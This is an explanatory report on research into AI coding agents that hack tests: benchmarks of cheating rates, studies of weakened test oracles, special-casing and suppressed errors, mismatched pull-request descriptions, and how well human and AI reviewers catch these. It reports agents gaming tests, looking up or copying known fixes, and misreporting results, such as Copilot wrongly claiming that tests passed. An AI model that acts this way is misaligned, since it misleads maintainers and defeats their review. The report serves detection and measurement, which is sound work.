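In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) of Northwestern University collected 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects. They gave an agent the faulty code and a description of the bug, then built the patched program and ran it ten times on the input known to crash the original. They also ran the project's existing tests. Finally, to check the patch against what the maintainers wanted, they ran the tests that the maintainers had added with their own fix.

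In one bug, PHP's range() function crashed when a program passed it a number and an empty list. The maintainers corrected the faulty type check. A more defensive patch would raise an error whenever either argument was not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one also rejects a number paired with a numeral stored as text, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the maintainers' new test detects the difference.

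*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Help Net Security) reports results for three generations of Claude models. The newest model's patches stopped the crash in about 90% of cases and passed the maintainers' tests in about 61%. About a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed those tests.

That third is not a hacking rate, because the maintainers' tests show whether a patch behaves as the maintainers intended, not why it fails. A programmer could write the defensive PHP patch in good faith, especially after reading a bug report that describes only the crash. A maintainers' test may also enforce a design decision that the agent had no way of knowing about. Some failures came from the test setup itself. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the setup recorded a failure because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file.

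The figure may also miss another kind of cheating, in which an agent copies the original fix and so passes every test. Help Net Security describes agents that did this after finding the fix through a web search or in the project's history.

Maintainers can still infer from the figure that when an agent reports that a crash is gone, its patch may well have broken something they wanted to keep. Le and colleagues argue that a patch that silences the crash and breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it hides the fault and gives false assurance. They also warn that developers increasingly train new models on successful benchmark runs, so false successes become training examples for later models.

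Many benchmarks can't detect the problem. In *PatchBench* (2026), Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 security tasks under an older benchmark's original checks. *PatchBench* cautions that a pass may come from a remembered fix or a patch that only suppresses the crash.

### How much one model varies between tasks

*CheatBench* covers the newest models and ten kinds of work. In most categories, Phan and colleagues give the agent a task it is meant to do itself and leave a clue to a planted answer. They count an agent as cheating if it tries to obtain or use the answer, but not if it only comes across the clue. The benchmark does not measure edits to tests. Even its software tasks, presented to the agent as a job interview, mainly record whether the agent looked for the existing fix in the project's history or online.

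| Model | Board games | Creative writing | Knowledge work | Mathematical research | Software engineering | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 5% | 100% | 92% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 35% | 55% | 90% | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 80% | 94% | 75% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 100% | 40% | 98% | 5% | 75% |

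Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of its games and in every knowledge-work assignment, which involved producing business documents for a client. Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating rate but still cheated in most of the mathematics tasks. An overall average for either model would hide how much its rate varies by type of task, which users need to know.

Honest work could not pass in either the writing or the knowledge-work tasks, because the checker accepted only a near copy of a reference file outside the materials supplied to the agent. Fable 5.1 tried to reach or reuse the reference in 5% of the writing tasks and 100% of the knowledge-work tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 100% of the writing tasks and 40% of the knowledge-work tasks. The impossibility of passing honestly can't alone explain these rates. The writing prompt described an interviewer assessing the agent's ability and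 the knowledge-work prompt described a bid for a contract, so the models may have drawn different conclusions about what was allowed. The tasks also differ in other ways, and the benchmark doesn't test which difference mattered.

Results also depend on the software around the model. Phan and colleagues ran each of six models in its developer's own agent program and in a general-purpose one. The average for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was 42% in Meta's program and 97% in the general-purpose one, while GPT-6 Astra's was nearly the same in both.

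### Why these are not rates for ordinary work

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but it appears in enough of these experiments to show how far the task and the method of counting can move a result:

| Task | GPT-5's rate | What the researchers counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench issues with one wrong expected value | 76% | Passing the tests | Zhong and colleagues |
| Contest problems with one wrong expected value | 2.9% | Passing the tests | Zhong and colleagues |
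| Unambiguous contest problems | 0.7% | Hard-coded answers | Gabor and colleagues |
| Ambiguous contest problems | 44% (4 of 9) | Hard-coded answers | Gabor and colleagues |
| Ordinary SWE-bench Pro issues | 0% | Seeking an existing fix or tampering with the evaluation | Phan and colleagues |
| Factoring a large number without using code | 100% | Forbidden computation, reading the answer or tampering with the score | Phan and colleagues |

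To estimate a rate for ordinary work, one would have to know how often each condition arises there:

overall rate = sum over conditions of (share of tasks in the condition × hack rate in that condition).

The experiments estimate only the hack rate in each condition. None measured what share of an agent's tasks have a test that contradicts the requirement, and the overall hack rate depends heavily on that share. Suppose GPT-5 hacked 76% of the tasks with such a test and 0.7% of the rest. Its overall rate would be about 2.2% if 2% of its tasks had such a test, and about 8.2% if 10% did.

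The hack rates might not carry over to ordinary work either. GPT-5's rate on conflicting contest problems ranged from 92% to 1% depending on how strictly the instructions required it to put the specification first. A developer who writes "make the tests pass" gives looser instructions than those used for most of the *ImpossibleBench* results. Some of the experiments may therefore underestimate the problem in ordinary work, even though their tasks are unusually likely to provoke hacking. Phan and colleagues also stress that a low score on their benchmark shows only that an agent ignored the opportunities to hack that they had planted.

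Other published percentages can look more general than they are. The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that five OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Those runs were exercises in breaking into simulated computer systems, and the cheating consisted of shortcuts, workarounds and prohibited actions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied 103 sessions in which the model Qwen3.5-27B attempted deliberately impossible tasks, and 42 of the sessions ended in a successful hack. They used the sessions to develop ways of detecting and preventing hacks, so 42 out of 103 is weak evidence of how often the model hacks elsewhere.

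Agents might also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *CheatBench*, agents cheated in 74.6% of the sessions where they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. This comparison gives no sign that suspicion made them more honest. However, agents that look for a planted answer also have more chances to notice that it was planted, and agents may suspect a test without saying so.

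## How such changes pass review and get merged

Review is the main chance to stop an agent's hack from being merged and reaching other people. Whether it works depends on how often a person looks at an agent's change, what that person can see, and how well they judge it. Researchers have measured these separately, but none of the main studies planted hacks in pull requests and counted how many the reviewers caught, so the catch rate is unknown.

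### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer usually has the CI result, a description written by the agent, and the diff. CI still passes when the agent has weakened a test or special-cased the code, but if the result lists how many tests ran, a drop in that number can be a clue. The diff contains the whole edit, but the reviewer has to work out what each changed line does.

| Edit | CI result | Diff |
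|---|---|---|
| Changed expected value | Pass | Shows both values, but not which is right |
| Skipped test | Pass, with one more test skipped | Shows the skip marker |
| Deleted test | Pass, with one test fewer | Shows the deleted lines, but not whether the feature still matters |
| Special case for a tested input | Pass | Shows the new branch, which is obvious only if it names the test's value |
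| Suppressed error | Pass | Shows code that looks like ordinary error handling |
| Changed test settings | Pass, perhaps with fewer tests | Shows a line far from the tests it affects |
| Test that cannot fail | Pass, with one more test | Looks like extra protection |

A reviewer who knows the shop's prices will see that an order of 150 should not cost 150. Other reviewers have to look up the pricing rule, and they are less likely to do so when the diff is long. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,262 changes that agents proposed to make software faster, three of which each touched more than 100 test files. When Codex adapted existing tests, it mostly regenerated snapshots, and few reviewers are likely to compare a hundred of those line by line. Complexity may also make reviewers less accurate. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an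 experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling the code as human or AI work made no clear difference.

The agent's description of a change can be the quickest way to find a hack, if the agent discloses it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had reversed a wrong assertion, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 cited backward compatibility to justify code that contradicted the request. A reviewer who read only these summaries would have learned about the first edit but accepted the second.

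Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that don't match the code in 23,247 agent pull requests. They scored each description by a formula:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

The scope term compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type term checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, and the task-type term checks whether the wording suits the kind of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below it. In a hand-labelled sample, the method found 55% of the mismatches, and 74% of the pull requests it flagged were mismatches.

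Gong and colleagues also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45.4% the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. Omissions are the greater danger with hacks, because a reviewer who looks for a claimed change will notice that it is missing, but has no reason to look for an edit to a test that the description doesn't mention.

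Maintainers merged 115 of the 406 pull requests with serious mismatches (28.3%), compared with 80.0% of the others. This gap probably overstates how well they filter out mismatches, because GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's Codex, at 62.5% against 87.2%, and was not statistically significant for Cursor.

The 1.7% doesn't estimate how often agents conceal hacks. Suppose an agent changes the shop's expected total to 150 and describes the change as "Fix discount calculation and update tests". If it also edits the discount function in some way, the description mentions the right kinds of file and fits a bug fix, so it would probably score well.

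### How often a person looks

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review, a figure taken from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma and others, 2026). *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) found that only 1,501 (22%) of the 6,819 agent pull requests that developers accepted in public projects up to August 2025 had any review comments. Developers added their own commits to roughly a quarter of the accepted pull requests and accepted the rest unchanged.

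A change with no recorded review may still have been checked, since a developer can give an agent a task, read the result carefully, and merge it without writing anything. This is common with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, where the person who ran the agent can often merge its work. Qi and colleagues found that in the projects most willing to merge agent work, 97% of the merged Codex speed-ups had no third-party review, so at best only the person who requested the change had checked it.

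Review records can also overstate how much attention humans gave a change. In crewAI, a project for building teams of agents, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had a comment that was posted from a maintainer's account but written by AI agents. On 162 of them, that was the only comment from anyone but the author. A study that classifies reviewers by account would count all of these comments as human reviews.

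### Merging without a passing result

Cynthia and colleagues also examined the state of CI when developers merged agent work. They included only pull requests merged by the same developer who had given the agent the task. They divided developers into core and peripheral, with core developers being the fifth who had authored or reviewed the largest share of their project's pull requests.

| Merged by | All checks passed | Checks failed | No checks ran |
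|---|---|---|---|
| Core developers | 51.2% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| Peripheral developers | 43.1% | 20.0% | 19.1% |

The published categories don't account for about a fifth of the pull requests in each group. Some projects may have no CI, so "no checks ran" doesn't always mean somebody bypassed a check. Still, developers merged many agent changes without a clean CI result.

Merging code despite a failing test also lets faulty code in, but the consequences differ from those of a hack. If a developer merges the shop's faulty discount while its test is failing, the test keeps failing until someone repairs the code or changes the test, whereas if the agent has rewritten the test, the next person sees only passing tests. Strict CI rules prevent merges with failing tests, but they also require an agent to get a pass before anyone can merge its work, so by themselves they don't stop it from rewriting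 the test.

In one pull request, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to migrate a set of user-interface tests. The first attempt failed CI, and Copilot then incorrectly reported that all the tests were passing. After more failures, it changed the tests to match what the component did. The developer accepted the work with two integration checks still failing. Changing the tests may have been right, because the task was to migrate them. It may also have made the tests expect faulty behavior from the component, and CI would have given the same result either way.

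### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

Review is under more pressure where agents write most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed software company using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

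Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume had grown 3.1 times but the number of people reviewing only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
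|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that a person approved without writing anything stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but reviewers had more to read, and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

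The change hardly showed in the company's usual indicators. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. They take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that merge and revert rates miss defects and maintenance problems. The standard for merging may also have changed, which would make a steady merge rate weak evidence of steady quality.

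Revert rates are an especially poor way to detect hacks. Developers usually revert a change after they see it break something, and a weakened test removes one of the signals that would have shown them the break. The study doesn't show that the company merged many weakened tests, but its revert rate might have looked the same if it had.

There is also some evidence of real scrutiny. After the target was set, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They didn't go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues regard the company as a favourable setting for AI adoption because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, so the figures may not apply to other firms.

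### What maintainers catch when they read closely

Reviewers say they hold AI code to a higher standard. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-authored pull requests than for human-authored ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. They also relied less on test coverage and more on working through critical cases themselves, which is a good way to find special-casing. But these are self-reports, and repository data suggest that many agent changes never get this scrutiny.

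METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a better idea of what careful reading can achieve. METR paid four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches addressed old issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and 265 had passed its tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

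The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this as the baseline and divided each model's approval rate by it, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Before this adjustment, the maintainers approved only about a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. After it, METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of those patches. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from so few patches, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty.

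Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, some because they broke other code, and some because they didn't fix the issue, so the rejected half isn't a measure of how often agents hack. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after comments. The functional failures are the most relevant here because they show that experienced maintainers can find faults in code that passed its tests.

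METR's study can't show whether maintainers would have noticed a weakened test. METR asked them to ignore the usual requirements for tests, and they had no CI results for the patches beyond being told that the code had passed an automated grader. In the baseline, maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, so a borderline edit to a test might get through or not depending on who reviews it.

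### Merged fixes with tests that prove little

A pull request to speed up a program should come with a measurement, since ordinary tests pass whether or not the code has become faster. Qi and colleagues tested 30 agent-written speed-ups that maintainers had merged, running the old and new code at three workload sizes. At the main size, 18 achieved the claimed speed-up, three improved by less than the agent had claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or were slower.

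All 30 performance fixes had changed at least one test. The researchers could run the changed tests on the old code for 28 of the fixes, and for 17 of those the tests passed there too. Most of these 17 fixes are probably not hacks, because their tests may only guard existing behaviour, but the tests give a reviewer no evidence that the speed-up worked. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason.

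Some speed tests set the time limit too high to be useful. In one pull request, Copilot added a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed. A reviewer can see the limit in the diff but has to time the old code to know that the limit is too high.

Reviewers sometimes tighten these time limits. In the scheduling program Cal.com, the agent Devin reported cutting one calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds and added a test with a two-second limit. A maintainer suggested one second instead, and the project merged the change about an hour after Devin opened it. Nobody reported running the measurement again. The test would catch a return to the old six-second code, but it would still pass if the calculation lost most of its new speed.

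On tests that the researchers generated, 14 of the 30 merged speed-ups behaved differently from the old code in ways their descriptions didn't mention. Ten of these failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. The agents' own tests had not covered any of these inputs. For example, a search function in the java-util library could no longer find keys added in descending order, a bug the project later fixed.

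These proportions don't apply to merged agent code in general. Qi and colleagues chose fixes they could build and run in isolation, which favoured small changes whose gains easily disappear. They also re-ran 23 rejected speed-ups and confirmed the claimed gain in only six. They used a different method for these, so the two results can't show whether maintainers tend to pick the fixes that work.

In their larger sample of 1,262 fixes, maintainers accepted 55% of the decided fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that didn't. Acceptance varied much more with how often the project had merged agents' pull requests in the past. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%.

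Whether a change gets merged can depend on who submits it, even when the code is the same. Devin proposed deleting two lines in crewAI that, by its account, put duplicate results into a model's instructions. The pull request got an AI-written comment but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and the project merged the change within 14 minutes. Here, distrust of an agent delayed a reasonable change. The same reliance on reputation could let a hack through in a project that merges nearly everything its agents produce.

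### Agents as reviewers

Automated reviewers can read every diff, which overloaded human reviewers can't, but they might miss the same problems as the agents that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model. He and colleagues studied a company that had begun to let some pull requests through with only AI review and automatic approval, and they note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such reviewers.

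*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested two abilities a reviewing agent would need. In one set of simulated tasks, a teammate with scripted lines repeatedly urged the model to take an unsafe shortcut. In another, the model took over a session in which a weaker model had cheated on tests or written a false record. To pass, it had to check the inherited work, repair it, tell the team, and avoid making false claims about it. Each model's score covered only tasks it could solve alone.

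| Model | Resisting an unsafe shortcut | Taking over flawed work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 64% |

All five models nearly always refused the shortcut, but most did worse when they took over finished work that was already flawed. The five models averaged 81% on these takeover tasks, compared with 97% on similar tasks without the flaw. Reviewing a pull request is more like the takeover tasks, because a hack is usually part of finished work and nobody asks the reviewer to approve cheating. A model that would refuse to disable a test might still approve a diff in which another agent had disabled one.

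The scores show that a model's refusal to cheat is weak evidence that it will catch cheating by others, but they don't measure the share of hacks that an automated reviewer would miss. A reviewer only has to notice the problem and object, whereas these models also had to repair the work and report it, so some of the failures may have come after the model had found the hack. Each set also had only 30 tasks, and the models ran with little reasoning by default.

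## How often weakened tests and special cases turn up in merged code

Merged changes stay in a repository's history, so researchers can search them later for weakened tests. The most useful comparison comes from Milanese and colleagues, who collected 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. They classed 18,375 as agent-supported because a branch name, label, author or co-author pointed to a coding agent. They treated the other 95,759 as human-authored, although some developers may have used agents that left no trace.

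Every project in the sample had at least ten pull requests from agents and ten from people, so the team could compare the two on the same code. The median project had only three authors and was just over a year old, so the results are limited evidence about large, established software.

### Tests that lose their assertions

Milanese and colleagues had read reports of agents editing tests to make them pass, and they looked for the most obvious sign of this, which was a test that lost its explicit oracle by having one before the pull request and none afterwards. A test had an explicit oracle if its own code contained an assertion, checked that the program had made a particular call, or declared that it expected a particular error. If an agent removed the assertion from the online shop's discount test and left the rest, the test would count as having lost its oracle.

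| | Agent-supported | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Modified tests compared | 57,858 | 336,752 |
| Tests that lost their oracle | 458 | 1,658 |
| Share | 0.79% | 0.49% |

By this count, tests lost their oracles about 1.6 times as often in agent-supported work. But the team also fitted a statistical model, which gave the opposite result. Its odds ratio of 0.008 means that in a typical project, the odds of a modified test losing its oracle were about 125 times lower when an agent was involved.

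The two results differ because they average in different ways. The shares in the table pool the tests from all the projects, so a few pull requests that strip the assertions from many tests can dominate them. The model compares agents with people within each project and estimates the difference for a typical project. This matters because agents are more common in some kinds of project than in others. In the pooled data, for example, agents and people changed test code about equally often (60.1% and 59.4% of pull requests). Within a typical project, and for changes of the same size, agents changed it more often (55.0% against 45.8%).

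The pooled result can conflict with the result in a typical project. Suppose that in each of ten projects, agents modify 100 tests and people modify 1,000. People remove the oracle from five tests in every project. Agents remove it from ten tests in one project and from none in the other nine. Overall, agents have removed the oracle from 1% of the tests they modified and people from 0.5%, yet agents have the lower rate in nine of the ten projects.

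That clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Agents modified about 148 tests per project on average. At the human rate of 0.5%, that would produce less than one lost oracle per project, so many projects would show none even if agents lost oracles as often as people do.

The model allows the difference between agents and people to vary by project, and for lost oracles it varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 6.29 on the model's logarithmic scale. A project one standard deviation above the centre would have an odds ratio of about 4, and a project one standard deviation below would have an odds ratio of about 0.00001. Most projects had estimates close to the central odds ratio of 0.008, probably because they had too few lost oracles to shift the estimate, but others had far higher ones. Because a single odds ratio can't summarise this pattern, Milanese and colleagues don't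 treat 0.008 as evidence that agents remove oracles less often than people do.

They estimate that agents do worse than people in 22% of the repositories. This figure matches the share of the model's curve that lies above an odds ratio of 1. It is not a count of 86 projects where somebody observed the problem, so it deserves some of the same caution as the 0.008. Firmer evidence is that seven repositories had confidence intervals entirely above 1, and none had an interval entirely below 1.

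Even those seven intervals may be too narrow. Most pull requests removed no oracles and a few removed many, so the team couldn't estimate how much pull requests differ from one another and had to leave that variation out of the model. A single pull request that removes 50 tests therefore counts as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

The losses may not all be hacks, either. If a developer moves the same assertion from ten tests into one shared helper function, the tests are no weaker, but all ten would count as having lost their oracles. The team did not check how many of the cases were like this. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken the tests they modify more often than developers do.

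The average of 0.79% describes almost no individual project, because lost oracles are concentrated in a few. Most maintainers would find none in their agents' work, and a few would find a lot. Nobody has reported what those few projects have in common. The cause could be one large refactoring, one developer's instructions, or an agent that had learned to get its tests passing in the wrong way.

### Weakening that the count leaves out

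The 0.79% figure covers only lost oracles, which are one form of test weakening. If an agent changes the shop's expected total from 135 to 150, the test is not counted because it still has an assertion. The figure also excludes tests that an agent skips and tests whose assertions it loosens. It is therefore not an upper limit on weakening, and it is not a count of hacks either.

Edits to assertions are far more common than lost oracles. In a typical project, agents and people each removed or rewrote an assertion in about 14% of the tests they modified. Agents added or rewrote one in 23.5% of the tests they modified, compared with 19.6% for people. Most of these edits are presumably ordinary maintenance, but they would include any falsified expected values.

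Agents also have fewer opportunities to weaken existing tests because they modify or delete them less often. For changes of the same size in the same project, Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported pull requests were more likely to add a test, by about 7 to 10 percentage points. They were less likely to modify a test, by 5 to 8 points, or to delete one, by 1 to 4 points. The gap in deletions was smallest for tests of the code that the pull request changed, which would make sense if agents mostly delete a test when the change forces them to.

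A test that nobody has edited can also protect less than it appears to, if it still passes but no longer checks the updated behaviour. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and others in which coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests of this kind.

### Why another study arrives at 80%

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files from 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It found that 80.2% of the changes contained weak oracle signals or none.

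Each patch in the study combines all the changes that one pull request made to one test file. A program searched each patch's added lines for the assertion patterns of common test frameworks, then sorted the patch into one of eight categories. The five weak categories include patches with no assertion, patches that only check that a result exists, and patches whose only assertions test whether something is true or false. The strong categories include comparisons with an expected value and checks for a particular error. The program's labels matched human labels on 86.7% of a sample of 384 patches.

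The program read only added lines, so it missed anything a patch had removed and any assertions already in the file. A patch that only corrects a misspelt name in a thoroughly tested file contains no assertion, so it counts as weak. The table applies both methods to edits of the shop's discount test, as if the test were written in Java.

| Edit | Counts as a lost oracle? | Rating of the added lines |
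|---|---|---|
| Change the expected total from 135 to 150 | No | Strong |
| Remove the only assertion | Yes | Weak |
| Add a skip marker | No | Weak |
| Move the assertion into a helper function | Yes | Strong |
| Correct a misspelt name | No | Weak |
| Add a test that compares the total with itself | No | Strong |

Neither method would catch the false expected total, probably the most damaging edit in the table, and both would count at least one harmless edit against the agent.

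New files allow a fairer measure because every line in them is an added line. In those files, the share of patches with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. In seeming contrast, Milanese and colleagues found that only 6.4% of the tests agents added had no explicit oracle, compared with 10.6% of the tests people added.

Part of the gap comes from the two teams' different definitions. For example, Milanese and colleagues would count a test asserting that 1900 is not a leap year as having an oracle. Banik and colleagues would rate the same test weak if it used a plain true-or-false assertion, even though it fully checks that input. The two samples also differ in language, period and mix of agents, with Codex supplying 65% of the pull requests in *All Smoke, No Alarm*. Nobody has applied both definitions to the same tests, so the size of each effect is unknown.

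*All Smoke, No Alarm* gives good reason not to treat the presence of a test file as proof of testing, but its 80% figure does not measure how often agents weakened tests. It also does not compare agents' tests with people's, and the figures for new tests in the Java projects suggest that people's tests might not have scored any better.

### Tests written to fill a quota

In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) audited 18 applications for work that technically met a requirement without serving its purpose. Pairs of university students had built the applications with coding agents in one week, and the assignment required at least 100,000 lines of code. Three teams reached that target, all by including generated code that their applications never used.

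One of the three cases involved tests. In the Trim project, a script had generated 13 files of 1,000 tests each. The tests checked facts such as 179 being no greater than 1,000, and never ran the application's code. Together with the script, they made up 97% of the project's 201,848 lines. The other two teams had padded their projects with unused functions and copies of game content. One of those teams had also rewritten its repository's history. If that counted as a separate case, tests would account for one case in four.

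This is a tiny sample, and it doesn't measure how agents respond to failing tests. The students were trying to reach a line count for a grade, and they decided to submit the padding. One agent proposed generating code in bulk when a student asked how to reach the target, while another warned that doing so would be deceptive. Trim's team kept no record of its sessions, so the agent's part in writing those tests is unclear.

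The audit is more useful as a warning about false positives in automatic detection. Pinto and colleagues searched for test files that imported no application code and flagged 11 projects. A manual check confirmed none of the suspicions outside Trim. Some flagged tests, for instance, exercised the application through its web interface and did not need to import it.

### No count of special-casing or suppressed errors

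Nobody appears to have published a census of special-casing or error suppression in merged agent code.

The nearest large count is of code problems in general, rather than weakened tests and special cases specifically. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran standard code-checking tools on the files before and after 302,600 commits by AI coding assistants, in more than 6,000 projects. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Almost nine in ten of the problems were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong.

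The team excluded test files, so this count can't include weakened tests. It could include some suppressed errors, since a checking tool can warn about code that catches every error and does nothing. But the shop's function that priced an unlisted lamp at zero caught only one type of error and returned an ordinary number. To flag that function, a tool would need information about what the code should do, such as the fact that the lamp isn't free. It would need the same kind of information to flag special-casing, because a branch for an order of 150 is valid code.

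Existing tests won't reveal many of these faults either. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, no existing test ran any changed line. Where no test runs an agent's code, the agent has no failing test to get around, which may reduce the number of hacks, but a swallowed error there could go unnoticed for a long time.

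### What a census would need

Counting these cases would first require a record of what each change was supposed to do. Without the shop's pricing rule, nobody can tell whether 135 or 150 is the right total. The record also has to be independent of the agent, because otherwise the code could be judged against the agent's own account. In the student projects, the rules required a written specification before the code, but agents committed 69% of the specifications, and one team rewrote its commit history to backdate specifications it had added later.

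Next, the researchers would have to run the code on inputs that the agent's tests did not use. For the shop, they might try orders of 120 and 160 as well as 150, which would expose a special case. To find suppressed errors, they could remove an item from the price list and check whether the program reports an error. They could also restore the old version of each changed test and run it on the new code. If a test failed, they would know where to look, but they would still need the pricing rule to decide whether the test or the code was wrong.

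Old software is hard to run at this scale. Milanese and colleagues could automatically build only 150 of their 391 projects, and they got usable before-and-after test runs from 95. Projects that build easily may also have better tests, so a census limited to them could give too favourable a picture.

The study would need a human baseline from the same projects. People made most of the pull requests in the Java sample and accounted for 1,658 of its 2,116 lost oracles, so counting only the agents' 458 would have made the problem look peculiar to agents. The study would also need large samples. If 2% of agent pull requests and 1% of human ones contained a hack, researchers would need to examine roughly 2,300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if the hacks were concentrated in a few projects, as the lost oracles were.

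They would also have to set their counting rules in advance, since a definition of tampering as broad as the one in *The Verification Horizon* would include a lot of routine maintenance. The detector that Kim and colleagues used treats a skip marker added to an existing test as a signal of a hack by itself. It also reports new tests that cannot fail, but doesn't count them as signals of a hack. A census that copied this rule would leave out tests like Trim's.

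### How accurate a detector would have to be

Nobody could read tens of thousands of pull requests closely, so a count of weakened tests and special cases would probably use a language model to find candidates. Deshpande and colleagues tested models on this task with their 517 synthetic coding sessions, 249 of which contained no hack. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

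The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks that the model detected, but the score is actually a macro F1. For one class of sessions, F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sessions that belong in the class, with recall, the share of the class that the model flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the average of this score for the hacked sessions and for the honest ones. On the full set of 517, a detector that labeled every session honest would catch no hacks and still score about 33%. The published scores therefore don't show how many hacks a census would miss. They also don't distinguish missed hacks from false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, it never flagged an honest session, but it missed most of the hacks.

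False alarms matter more in a census than in the benchmark, because about half of the benchmark's sessions contain hacks and the share in real pull requests is probably far smaller. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pull requests contain a hack, and a detector catches 60% of hacks and wrongly flags 3.5% of honest work. The 60% is invented, but the 3.5% is the share of honest sessions that all three of the best models in the benchmark flagged. The detector would catch 12 hacks and wrongly flag about 34 honest pull requests, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

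Researchers can correct for known errors with a standard formula:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

Here the detector flagged 4.6% of the pull requests, and the formula recovers the true 2%. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the researchers thought that rate was 4.5% instead of 3.5%, they would estimate that 0.2% of pull requests contained a hack. If they thought it was 2.5%, they would estimate 3.7%. Having people check every flagged case would remove most of the false alarms, but it would not find the hacks the detector missed.

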